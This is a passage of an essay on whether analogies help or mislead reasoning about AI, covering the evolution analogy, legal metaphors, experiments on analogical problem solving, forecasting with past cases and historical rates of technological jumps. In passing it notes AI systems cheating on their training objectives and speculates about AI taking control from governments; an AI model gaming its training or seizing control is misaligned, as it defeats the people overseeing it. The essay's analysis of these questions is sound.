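Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting genes that affect what feels rewarding. Each person's values then formed through experience. Developers can adjust the trained system itself and reward it for behaviour close to what they want, so the right-hand column seems the better match.

### Landmines for hubcaps

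Pope uses arithmetic to explain the leap in human ability. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. In other animals, he says, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of their learning on through culture. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learned reached the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

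On this account, the leap happened because evolution had been wasting nearly all learning. AI developers have no waste on that scale to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small systems, deleting each one and keeping only a slight change to the design. Pope mentions one method that, like evolution, has two levels of learning, and that used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner level than on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that inner computing.

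He illustrates the point with EVO-Inc., an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this about their own cars. Similarly, Pope argues, if we understand why human abilities leapt ahead, and that cause is missing from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI altogether. (He is using an analogy to attack an analogy, but it is a good one, because he says exactly what it is meant to show.)

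Pope doesn't rule out very rapid progress, because AI systems might do AI research or seek out training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave developers time to experiment.

### The answers to Pope

Pope's account of other animals is too simple. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from older birds. Some of what these animals learn therefore outlasts them, yet they had no leap like ours. Something else must have mattered too, perhaps how much humans can pass on or how accurately. This weakens Pope's case, which depends on knowing what caused the human leap well enough to say that AI development lacks that cause.

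Critics also think the fast routes he allows closely resemble the one he rules out. An AI that finds better ways to train its successor is doing roughly what people did when they found better ways to teach their children. If developers could run many fast copies of a competent AI researcher, it is not obvious why progress would speed up less than it did with human culture.

The point about separate training runs is also less reassuring than it sounds. If what people want depends heavily on the conditions in which they learn, what an AI system wants may depend heavily on its training data and methods, both of which developers change with each more capable model.

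The best answer disputes the word "no" in Pope's title. Suppose human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, and most people consciously tried to have as many descendants as they could. Almost anyone would take that as a somewhat hopeful sign about AI. In probability theory, if one observation would lower the chance of a bad outcome, failing to observe it must raise that chance. So the actual history must be some evidence of danger, though perhaps very little if Pope is mostly right about the cause.

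Other people read the same history as a success, because humans are extremely numerous for a large animal. The brain has helped spread our genes even though hardly anyone thinks about genes. Whether evolution's "training" succeeded therefore depends on whether one looks at what individuals want or at how many of them there are. This seems to me the strongest support for Barnett in the dispute, since a writer can draw either conclusion from the same history.

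Pope's preferred comparison doesn't clearly give reason for hope either, because people don't simply come to value whatever rewarded them. Many would refuse a drug that promised endless pleasure, for example.

 

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will design most of the learning algorithm and be able to read it, even if they use an automated search to choose some settings, whereas natural selection had no such designer. This is true of the algorithm, but developers still can't read most of what a system learns with it, which is where any unwanted aims would be.

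The cheating by AI systems that Christiano described is now better evidence than either comparison. It shows directly that training for one thing can produce another, though the mismatch is far from the total one that Simplicia's opponent predicts. It supports Barnett's advice to argue from AI itself more than it supports his fairly hopeful expectations.

### Whether anyone can do without analogies

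In the essay, Barnett gives his own picture of AI systems. He expects them to be "born directly into our society", fill roles shaped for humans, share many of our concepts, work with people, and befriend hundreds of millions of them. Critics quickly noticed that this sounds like a description of children. If the passage had opened with inscrutable minds that learned manipulation from the internet, the same facts (that they are everywhere, talk to us constantly and offer friendship) would have sounded alarming. The critics think a hidden analogy is worse than an open one, because readers may mistake it for a technical argument and never check the comparison.

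Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument, and added a note to make this clearer. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the related objection that he also calls the picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Extrapolating means using today's AI as the source and future AI as the target. Today's AI is a much closer source than an octopus, but critics worry that its closeness makes people overconfident that present patterns will hold. They say that people who compare AI to aliens at least admit that nobody knows what is coming. Barnett doubts this, since the word "alien" makes him think of film creatures that share no history or concepts with us and will stop at nothing, which is probably what most people picture too.

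Other critics would judge an analogy only by the point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and a reader who objected that the two are very different would miss the point. On this view, as on Bartha's, it doesn't matter whether AI is more like aliens or domesticated animals overall. Barnett accepts much of this but still objects that people treat analogies unevenly. He says he gets more objections on the forum LessWrong when he compares AI to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing it to aliens, which nobody has observed. He admits that this rests on his own unreliable memory.

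Some defenders suggest that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain which fits better, or where AI lies between the two. This is a useful check only if the rival is one that opponents would choose. Cotra and Wiblin, for example, discussed Google Maps as a rival to the chimpanzee analogy, but Barnett says that few well-informed optimists think of AI in that way.

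Others would rank analogies last among the kinds of evidence, below reference classes and explicit models of how something works. On this view, people may answer one analogy with another, but should do so briefly and then examine where each fits. A count based on a reference class is also closer to an ordinary analogy the more easily an opponent can propose a different class.

An analogy can also start an investigation. Some people compare making AI pursue the right aims to steering a rocket. The comparison suggests looking at control problems in general, listing what engineers have to assume to solve them, and checking which of those assumptions hold for AI. It doesn't show that developers will miss the target, because an AI system's reasoning doesn't move through physical space as a rocket does.

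The two sides agree on a good deal once analogies used to explain are separated from analogies used as evidence. Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or show that something is possible. Most of his critics accept that a resemblance does not make an outcome likely, and that a good model should override it. They still disagree about what to do when nobody has a good model or an uncontroversial reference class. Barnett would rely on concrete evidence and claims about AI itself, while his critics doubt that anyone can think about an unfamiliar technology without comparing it to something. When governments have to act early, the critics seem to have the better case, provided that anyone using an analogy names a cause that can be looked for in AI.

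### Fifty-five comparisons

Lawyers and officials also use analogies to decide which rules apply, a use that Barnett's three don't quite cover. The choice of analogy then has legal effects even if it is no help in predicting anything. In the United States, for example, a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. The company behind a chatbot may get some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but it may be liable for false statements if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content.

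Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, lists 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorts them into five groups.

| Group | Examples | What they draw officials' attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Brain, alien, black box | Human-like traits, deception, lack of accountability |
| How it works | Agent, optimisation process, "stochastic parrot" | Misdirected goals, or the limits of mimicry |
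| How people relate to it | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" | Reliability, protection from abuse, ownership, parental duties |
| What people use it for | Weapon, adviser, new electricity | Arms control, privacy, effects across industry |
| What its side effects are | Pollutant, driver of catastrophe | Damage to public information, whether to pause development |

He argues that metaphors influence what people invent, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame their options, and how courts rule. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Official philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might themselves think. The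 Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, meanwhile, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build machines that think.

Analogies can also have more practical effects. Once the US military began to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, it had a reason to expand its role there, and it created a Cyber Command. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, which suggests infringement. Some people on the other side instead compare a generator to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy, which suggests fair use.

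Avoiding metaphors wouldn't solve the problem. Maas cites research finding that policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. The policymakers' definition may draw their attention to future threats. Exact legal wording can fail too. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry them through space without technically putting them in orbit.

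So Maas recommends comparing several metaphors openly and asking which features of AI each one highlights or hides, and which institutions it implies should be in charge. This is good advice for the 1996 law or for cyberspace. But he also says that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That holds only while nobody draws a prediction from it. If someone infers from the dynamo that AI will take forty years to affect productivity, the inference can be false.

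### The analogy trap

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make a stronger complaint about regulators. They describe an "analogy trap", in which officials fit AI into inherited categories because they already have rules for those categories. Each category leaves something out:

- If AI is a product, regulators check it when it enters the market, after developers have made the most important design choices.
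- If it is a platform, the law protects individual users but does little about effects on public debate as a whole.
- If it is critical infrastructure, inspectors test it in advance, which assumes that they can specify the risks beforehand.
- If it is a new industrial revolution, governments subsidise chips and compete for talent, and may neglect the people and communities affected.

The European Union's AI Act mixes several of these, and the paper argues that such mixtures lead to overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules. It draws a parallel with Bitcoin, which US law treats as property for tax and as a commodity for trading.

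The list of omissions is persuasive, but overlap alone is weak evidence of confusion. A car, too, is a product, a taxable possession, a source of pollution and a danger to pedestrians, and different laws deal with each. A patchwork of laws does harm when the laws conflict or when none of them covers an important danger, and regulators have to show this case by case.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. One of their examples is fraud-detection software that leads a bank to freeze an account. They don't claim that such a system is conscious or a legal person. They point out that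 institutions came to treat companies as actors because it was practical, not because anyone thought a company had a soul.

This is another analogy, with the corporation as its source, and Bartha's question applies to it too. Treating companies as actors works partly because courts can seize a company's assets and punish its directors. The fraud-detection software has neither assets nor directors, and a bank might be glad to blame it. For the comparison to improve accountability, lawmakers would have to supply what the software lacks, for example by making a named company pay for the software's decisions.

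## Do analogies improve judgement? Experiments and forecasting tests

Matthew Barnett thinks that analogies mostly mislead people about AI, while his critics doubt that anyone can think about something unfamiliar without them. For more than forty years, psychologists have tested claims like these about how people reason. Their experiments show how often people notice a useful analogy and how easily a useless one influences them. But the experiments use puzzles, invented crises and short news reports, so they don't show which analogies fit AI.

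### The general and the tumour

In the best-known experiments, people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to kill tissue only where they meet.

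In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but the dictator has mined them so that a large force would set off the mines and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups and sends one down each road, and the groups arrive together.

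Whether this story helped depended on what the researchers told people about it.

| What participants did first | Hint to use a story? | Participants | Suggested converging rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read no story | no | 50 | 8% |
| Read the story of the attack | yes | 47 | 76% |
| Memorised it with two unrelated stories | yes | 12 | 92% |
| Memorised it with two unrelated stories | no | 15 | 20% |

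The last two groups remembered the story equally well, but only three of the 15 people who got no hint found the answer. Two of those three gave an incomplete version and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person noticed the connection. In another experiment, 37 people memorised only the general's story. 43 percent had solved the problem before they got a hint, and 76 percent had solved it afterwards.

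These groups were small, but later work gave similar results. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that usually about 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 percent solve it with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that people who got the hint did significantly better.

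A good analogy can help a great deal, but people often fail to notice that they already know one. Nobody can give a minister a hint about which historical episode to apply to AI. The comparisons that dominate the debate may be the ones that come to mind most easily, and there may be better ones that nobody has thought to use.

A less famous result from the same experiments is about how people use an analogy once they have it. In one version of the story, the general divides his army because the dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see. This has little in common with the tumour problem, since the general isn't attacking anything and there are no mines. Even so, 49 percent of the people who read it suggested converging rays. They copied the general's solution although he had a different reason for it, and it happened to work for the tumour.

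Analogies don't always help. Gick and Holyoak asked another 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the tumour problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time. Only three of the other 21 did so. The researchers had asked for every idea, including ones that people later rejected, so some of the ten may not have believed in it. Spacing out the treatment doesn't help, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Asking Bartha's question about what produced the result in the source would have revealed the mistake. Small groups get past a mine because each is too light to set it off, but sending weak rays in succession doesn't make them harm only the tumour.

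The story also seems to have crowded out other ideas. Among people who read no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of those who read about the attack. The average number of other suggestions fell from 2.12 to 1.17. This matters little when the story leads to a good answer, but it could matter a lot for AI, where nobody knows what the good answer is. Someone who finds the comparison with conquest compelling might stop looking for policies that were unavailable to the Aztecs, such as testing an AI system many times before deploying it.

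### Boxcars and helicopters

People can also use an analogy they should ignore. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science undergraduates what the United States should do in an imaginary crisis in which a small country faced attack by an aggressive neighbour. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version that hinted at Vietnam, with refugees in small boats, Chinook helicopters and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of that war.

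None of these details affected the aggressor's aims or strength, yet the students who read the version with boxcars favoured more forceful intervention. People who remember the 1930s mainly for the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, learn from that period to resist aggressors early, while the usual lesson of Vietnam is to stay out.

In the tumour experiment, people missed a relevant story because armies and rays look different, whereas here they followed an irrelevant one because a train looked familiar. Surface likeness probably explains both mistakes, as it did when people remembered *Jurassic Park* mainly in response to scenarios that looked like it. It might also be the only reason a chatbot that calls itself "I" and apologises makes people think of a person or a child.

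The experiment had only 42 students, so it gives a poor estimate of how large the effect is. But Gilovich found the same mistake among people whose jobs included judging players. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

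A metaphor might influence people even if nobody offers it as an argument. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested this in *Metaphors We Think With*, using a report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. All readers saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus.

The researchers had first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. Proposals for crime followed the same pattern. Among 485 students, those who read a report describing crime as a beast were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and those who read one describing it as a virus were more likely to suggest reducing poverty and improving schools. A second experiment,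 with 347 people online, had a similar result even though its two reports differed by only one word.

Three further experiments were meant to find out how this worked:

- When 312 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, it made no difference to their proposals.
- When 185 people chose which aspect of the city to investigate, their choices tended to fit the metaphor at the start of the report.
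- When the metaphor came at the end of the report instead, it had no effect on the choices of 190 people.

The researchers concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. Most participants said the crime figures had influenced them, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor. According to the paper, the metaphor affected people's opinions more than whether they were Republicans or Democrats. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports follow-up experiments that again found an effect when people chose from a list of policies and so could compare the alternatives.

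Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments using the same report and list of policies. They added a plain version that called crime a "problem". In half the reports, they also removed other phrases that might have supported the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". The table, calculated from the numbers in the paper, shows how many people in each group put an enforcement policy first after reading.

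| Experiment | Participants | "Problem" | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Netherlands | 253 | 77% | 79% | 84% |
| 2, United States | 259 | 65% | 51% | 60% |
| 3, United States | 252 | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| 4, United States | 1,026 | 56% | 53% | 55% |

If the metaphor worked as expected, the "beast" column would have the highest figures and the "virus" column the lowest. This doesn't happen in any experiment, and the researchers found no significant effect of the metaphor. Their first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they would need at least 967 people to detect a small effect, so they recruited more than a thousand for the fourth experiment.

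Steen and colleagues found that people favoured enforcement more after reading the report than before, whichever word it used. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment. They attribute the rise to simply reading about crime. But part of it may be due to a change in the question, which was first about crime in the country's ten largest cities and then about a single city where crime was rising fast.

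One of the original researchers reanalysed these data and reported that they did contain an effect of the metaphor. Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also reproduced the main result of 2011. The entry *Metaphors We Think With* in FORRT's database of replication studies lists only this replication of the original paper, so someone who checked only there would not learn about the four experiments that found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that Americans' views on crime had shifted in the meantime but that the metaphors still had some influence. They stress that such research needs up-to-date information about what people already think.

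A 2019 meta-analysis by Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis combined many experiments on political metaphors and found that, on average, the metaphors influenced people's views somewhat. The Addison experiments therefore don't show that metaphors never matter. But the claim that one word can outweigh party loyalty without people noticing looks much too strong. Replacing the word "race" with "journey" would probably do little to change AI policy.

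### What Americans compare AI to

These experiments were about crime, on which most people already have opinions. Fewer people have settled opinions about AI, so metaphors might influence their views of it more. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that this makes public views of AI especially vulnerable. He says, for example, that talk of an AI "race" emphasises speed at the expense of safety. To build a system for classifying metaphors, Stone sorted 685 from an existing database, compared the results with 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 frames. The system could help researchers describe how people talk about AI, but it can't show that the talk changes anybody's mind. Stone's evidence for that comes from earlier experiments, including the disputed ones on crime.

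Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, they collected more than 12,000 over 12 months from a nationally representative sample. The answers ranged from "tool" to "thief". Over time, the metaphors became warmer and more humanlike but implied less competence, even though AI was improving quickly.

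Cheng and colleagues also found that the warmth and competence in people's metaphors predicted how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it, even after allowing for differences such as age. Making Science Public takes this as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust, but the metaphors could simply express opinions people already hold. Someone who trusts AI will naturally call it an assistant, and someone who thinks it has stolen their work will call it a thief.

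A better test would randomly assign people to read the same facts about AI with different comparisons, such as a new species, a child or an industrial revolution, and then ask which laws they support. It would need a control group that read only the facts, and at least a thousand participants if the effect is as small as the work on crime suggests. It should also ask people again some weeks later, because ministers make decisions long after reading the news. Matthijs Maas's examples of metaphors in AI policy come mostly from history, where people were not randomly assigned to metaphors.

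### Forecasting from several past cases

An analogy that changes someone's mind might improve their judgement. Researchers can test whether it does when they already know the outcome.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over river water. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions. Some used their unaided judgement. Others followed a procedure:

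1. List every similar past conflict you can think of.
2. Rate how similar each one is to the new conflict.
3. Say which of the possible decisions matches the outcome of each past conflict.

An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not list past conflicts and then ignore them in favour of their first impression.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
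| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who listed at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Without the procedure, the experts were hardly better than chance, so an improvement of 14 percentage points is substantial, though most forecasts made with it were still wrong. Working with other people didn't improve the forecasts further. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret, because experts who have lived through a similar dispute may be better at predicting such disputes by any method.

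In a related study from the same year, Green and Armstrong asked novices to imagine 100 situations similar to each conflict and estimate how many would end in each decision. These estimates were no more accurate than the answers novices gave when asked for the most likely decision. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's complaint that people call something a reference class when they haven't collected one, because imagined cases contain no information beyond what the forecaster already believed.

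In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private equity investors to estimate the return on a current deal and then compare it with similar past deals. The investors tended to expect a higher return than the past deals would suggest. In a second test, on film revenues, forecasts based on a wide set of films, with more similar films counting for more, were better than forecasts based on the one or two films that came to mind. This fits the results on conflicts. A likely reason is that the first film people remember is often unusually successful.

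Large forecasting tournaments provide some further support. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made volunteers' geopolitical forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate by the tournament's scoring rule. The training taught them to start from comparable past cases, but it also covered other skills, so the improvement can't be attributed to past cases alone.

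All of these forecasts concerned events that had already happened or soon would, which made it possible to score them but limits what they can tell us about AI. Someone predicting a film's revenue can draw on thousands of earlier films, released to much the same audience in much the same cinemas. The researchers can therefore show that using several films works better than using one, but not that any method works when there are no close cases. Green and Armstrong's procedure did best for experts with direct experience of a similar conflict, and nobody has direct experience of advanced AI.

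Forecasters can practise on smaller questions about AI, such as when a parliament will pass a particular law. A good record on these should increase our confidence in their next forecast about a law. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether AI could take control from governments, because that would happen at most once and might leave nobody to check the forecasts.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

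Students advising an imaginary country also lose nothing if they are wrong. Officials have more experience, more at stake, and colleagues who can argue with them. They may bargain and plan better than students, though experienced people also tend to be overconfident. Researchers have to turn to the historical record to learn how officials use analogies.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that analogies helped American officials make decisions on Vietnam. In his account, officials used them to define the problem, judge the stakes and find possible responses, and then to assess whether each response would succeed, whether it was morally right and what dangers it carried. Sceptics think that politicians decide first and then look for a precedent to justify the decision.

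The Korean War was an especially important analogy in 1965. Communist North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and American troops had helped drive the invaders back. This suggested that the United States should fight in Vietnam and could succeed. But China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border. Khong uses China's entry to explain why President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose to bomb North Vietnam gradually and rejected the heavier attacks that some generals wanted. The Munich agreement could explain why they thought they had to resist, but not why they showed so much restraint.

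Khong also points out that officials mentioned Korea in private meetings and documents, where they had less need to impress the public. This is good evidence that they took the comparison seriously, but weaker evidence that it changed their decisions, because they also had current intelligence about China and people argue for their favourite policies in private too. Gilovich's experiment adds a little evidence that analogies can affect decisions, because he assigned the reminders himself and the advice changed.

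One senior official, George Ball, challenged the Korean analogy in a long memorandum in October 1964, explaining how South Vietnam differed from Korea. Some of his points appear below, alongside similarities that other officials found more persuasive.

| | Korea, 1950 | Vietnam, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the country | Communist north, non-communist south | The same |
| Nearby power | China | China |
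| Form of the attack | An army crossed the border | Mostly guerrilla war, with support from the north |
| Government in the south | Firmly in place | Weak, after several coups |
| International support | United Nations mandate | No such mandate |

The differences matter more than the similarities here because they relate to how the Americans had succeeded in Korea, by pushing an army back over a border. It is much harder to help a government that may soon fall defeat guerrillas who live among the population.

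Ball preferred to compare the Americans with the French, who had lost their war in Vietnam after the defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered in a memorandum that the comparison didn't hold. He too listed differences, including that France had been a colonial power and that its people had been deeply divided over the war. In July Johnson sent many more troops.

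The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May discuss this episode in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which they based on a Harvard course for officials. They recommend that before using any analogy, people take a few minutes to list on a sheet of paper what is known, unclear and merely presumed about the present situation, and then the likenesses and differences between then and now.

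Bundy's memorandum shows how making a list can fail, because a person who has already chosen a policy can keep adding differences until an unwelcome precedent looks irrelevant. A list is a better check if the writer has to explain how each entry would change the outcome. For example, French colonial rule mattered if it was why so many Vietnamese fought, but American troops could face the same resistance if the Vietnamese saw them as another foreign army.

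Neustadt and May offer another test, called Alexander's question. In 1976, when American officials were considering mass vaccination against swine flu, a doctor named Russell Alexander asked what new evidence would change their minds. People who compare AI to the conquistadors or to electricity could answer the same question in advance. Someone who relies on the electricity comparison, for example, might say how many firms replacing most of their staff within a year would make them abandon it. Neustadt and May support their advice with case histories, not with trials comparing officials who used the method with officials who did not. Green and Armstrong's results give some reason to think that writing cases down helps, but they tested a different procedure.

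### How long regulation takes

A forecast based on past cases depends heavily on which cases the forecaster chooses. For example, someone might try to predict how long governments will take to regulate advanced AI by collecting technologies that caused public alarm and counting the years until the first binding national or international limit on each.

| Technology | Public alarm | Binding rule | Years |
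|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | 1974: leading biologists call for a pause on some experiments | 1976: US guidelines for federally funded laboratories | 2 |
| Nuclear testing | 1954: fallout from an American test sickens a Japanese fishing crew | 1963: treaty bans tests except those underground | 9 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: two chemists publish a warning | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 |
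| Leaded petrol | 1924: workers die making the additive | 1973: US limits on lead in petrol | 49 |

With an even number of cases, the median is the average of the two middle values, here 9 and 13, which gives 11 years. The mean is just over 18 years because leaded petrol took so long. Fairly reasonable changes to the list give very different answers, so a forecaster who reported only that "comparable technologies took 11 years to regulate" would sound better informed than they were.

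| Change | Years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 9, 13, 49 | 11 |
| Drop leaded petrol as too old | 2, 9, 13 | 9 |
| Drop recombinant DNA, since the guidelines did not bind private companies | 9, 13, 49 | 13 |
| Count ozone only to the US ban on most aerosol uses in 1978 | 2, 4, 9, 49 | 6.5 |
| Make that change and date the alarm over lead from new research in 1965 | 2, 4, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Add thalidomide (1961 to 1962) and the pesticide DDT (1962 to 1972) | 1, 2, 9, 10, 13, 49 | 9.5 |
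| Add two technologies that alarmed people but never got a binding rule | 2, 9, 13, 49, never, never | 31 |

The last row matters most. All four original cases ended in regulation, because those are the ones people remember when they think about regulation. A fair count must also include alarms that came to nothing, and adding just two of them nearly triples the median.

The starting date for AI is also uncertain. A median of 11 years gives 2025 if the alarm began in 2014, when Stephen Hawking and others warned about advanced AI, and 2034 if it began with the open letters of 2023. A binding rule may not be a good one, so a forecaster who wanted to predict effective regulation would need another set of dates, which people would dispute even more.

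The spread from 2 to 49 years is more informative than any of the medians because we can ask what caused it. Rules for recombinant DNA came quickly partly because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm, and because the government funded much of the research and could withdraw the money. Leaded petrol was profitable, and for decades the companies that made the additive also paid for much of the research into its safety. As with recombinant DNA, many of the people raising the alarm about AI work on the technology. But private companies pay for most of that work and expect to profit from it, so a government can't slow them down just by withholding grants.

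## Is the change likely to be abrupt and irreversible?

Whether two years, or even forty-nine, is a long time to wait for a law depends on how fast the thing it regulates is changing. With AI, at least three things can change at different speeds. Capability is what the systems can do when tested. Adoption is how many people and firms use them, and for how much of their work. Social consequence is what then happens to wages, safety and political power. Most comparisons people make concern only one of these.

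| Comparison | Speed it is about | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Capability | About a year, from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best |
| The dynamo | Adoption | Nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity |
| British wages after 1780 | Social consequence | About 60 years before wages caught up |
| Cortés in Mexico | Social consequence | Two years to the fall of the capital |

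The analogies to Go and the dynamo may both be right, since a machine can learn a skill in a year and still take decades to reach most workplaces. Some consequences, such as those of misuse, can occur without widespread adoption.

People also confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes the two. Continuous change can still be abrupt for people who need time to prepare. A river that rises steadily by ten centimetres an hour is abrupt for a family that needs a day to move its furniture.

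### Ten jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in past technologies to see how likely one is in AI. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, gathered from questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations and a bounty for readers. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they had no formal procedure for choosing among these, but favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find numbers. They ended up with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

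Each jump was measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only 5 years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

A jump counted as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a plain departure from it. Sixty-three events produced jumps of ten years or more, but only ten produced one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

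- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had looked for trends that jump, so they call this result a loose upper bound, and it doesn't imply that AI has a one-in-three chance of jumping. The sizes of the jumps are also uncertain because they depend on how the earlier trend is modeled. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better.

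A jump in a measurement is also weak evidence of how much people's lives change. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin caused no clear, sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and the printing press mainly made the number of books grow faster, with output doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

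The study covered two AI trends, chess ratings and results in the image-recognition contest that a program called AlexNet won in 2012. Neither trend jumped ahead by ten or more years' worth of progress at once. This is mild evidence that AI progress is smooth, but it comes from only two trends, both of which predate today's language models.

The most useful finding is probably that gradual improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump in what it achieves. Aeroplanes improved gradually in both speed and range after 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, not much faster than an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. By 1919, when aeroplanes could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. The record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped by the equivalent of centuries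 of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that someone watching the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles in the same way.

Similarly, an AI system that does nine-tenths of a job might look like a minor aid until it can do the last tenth.

### When a horse stops paying for its keep

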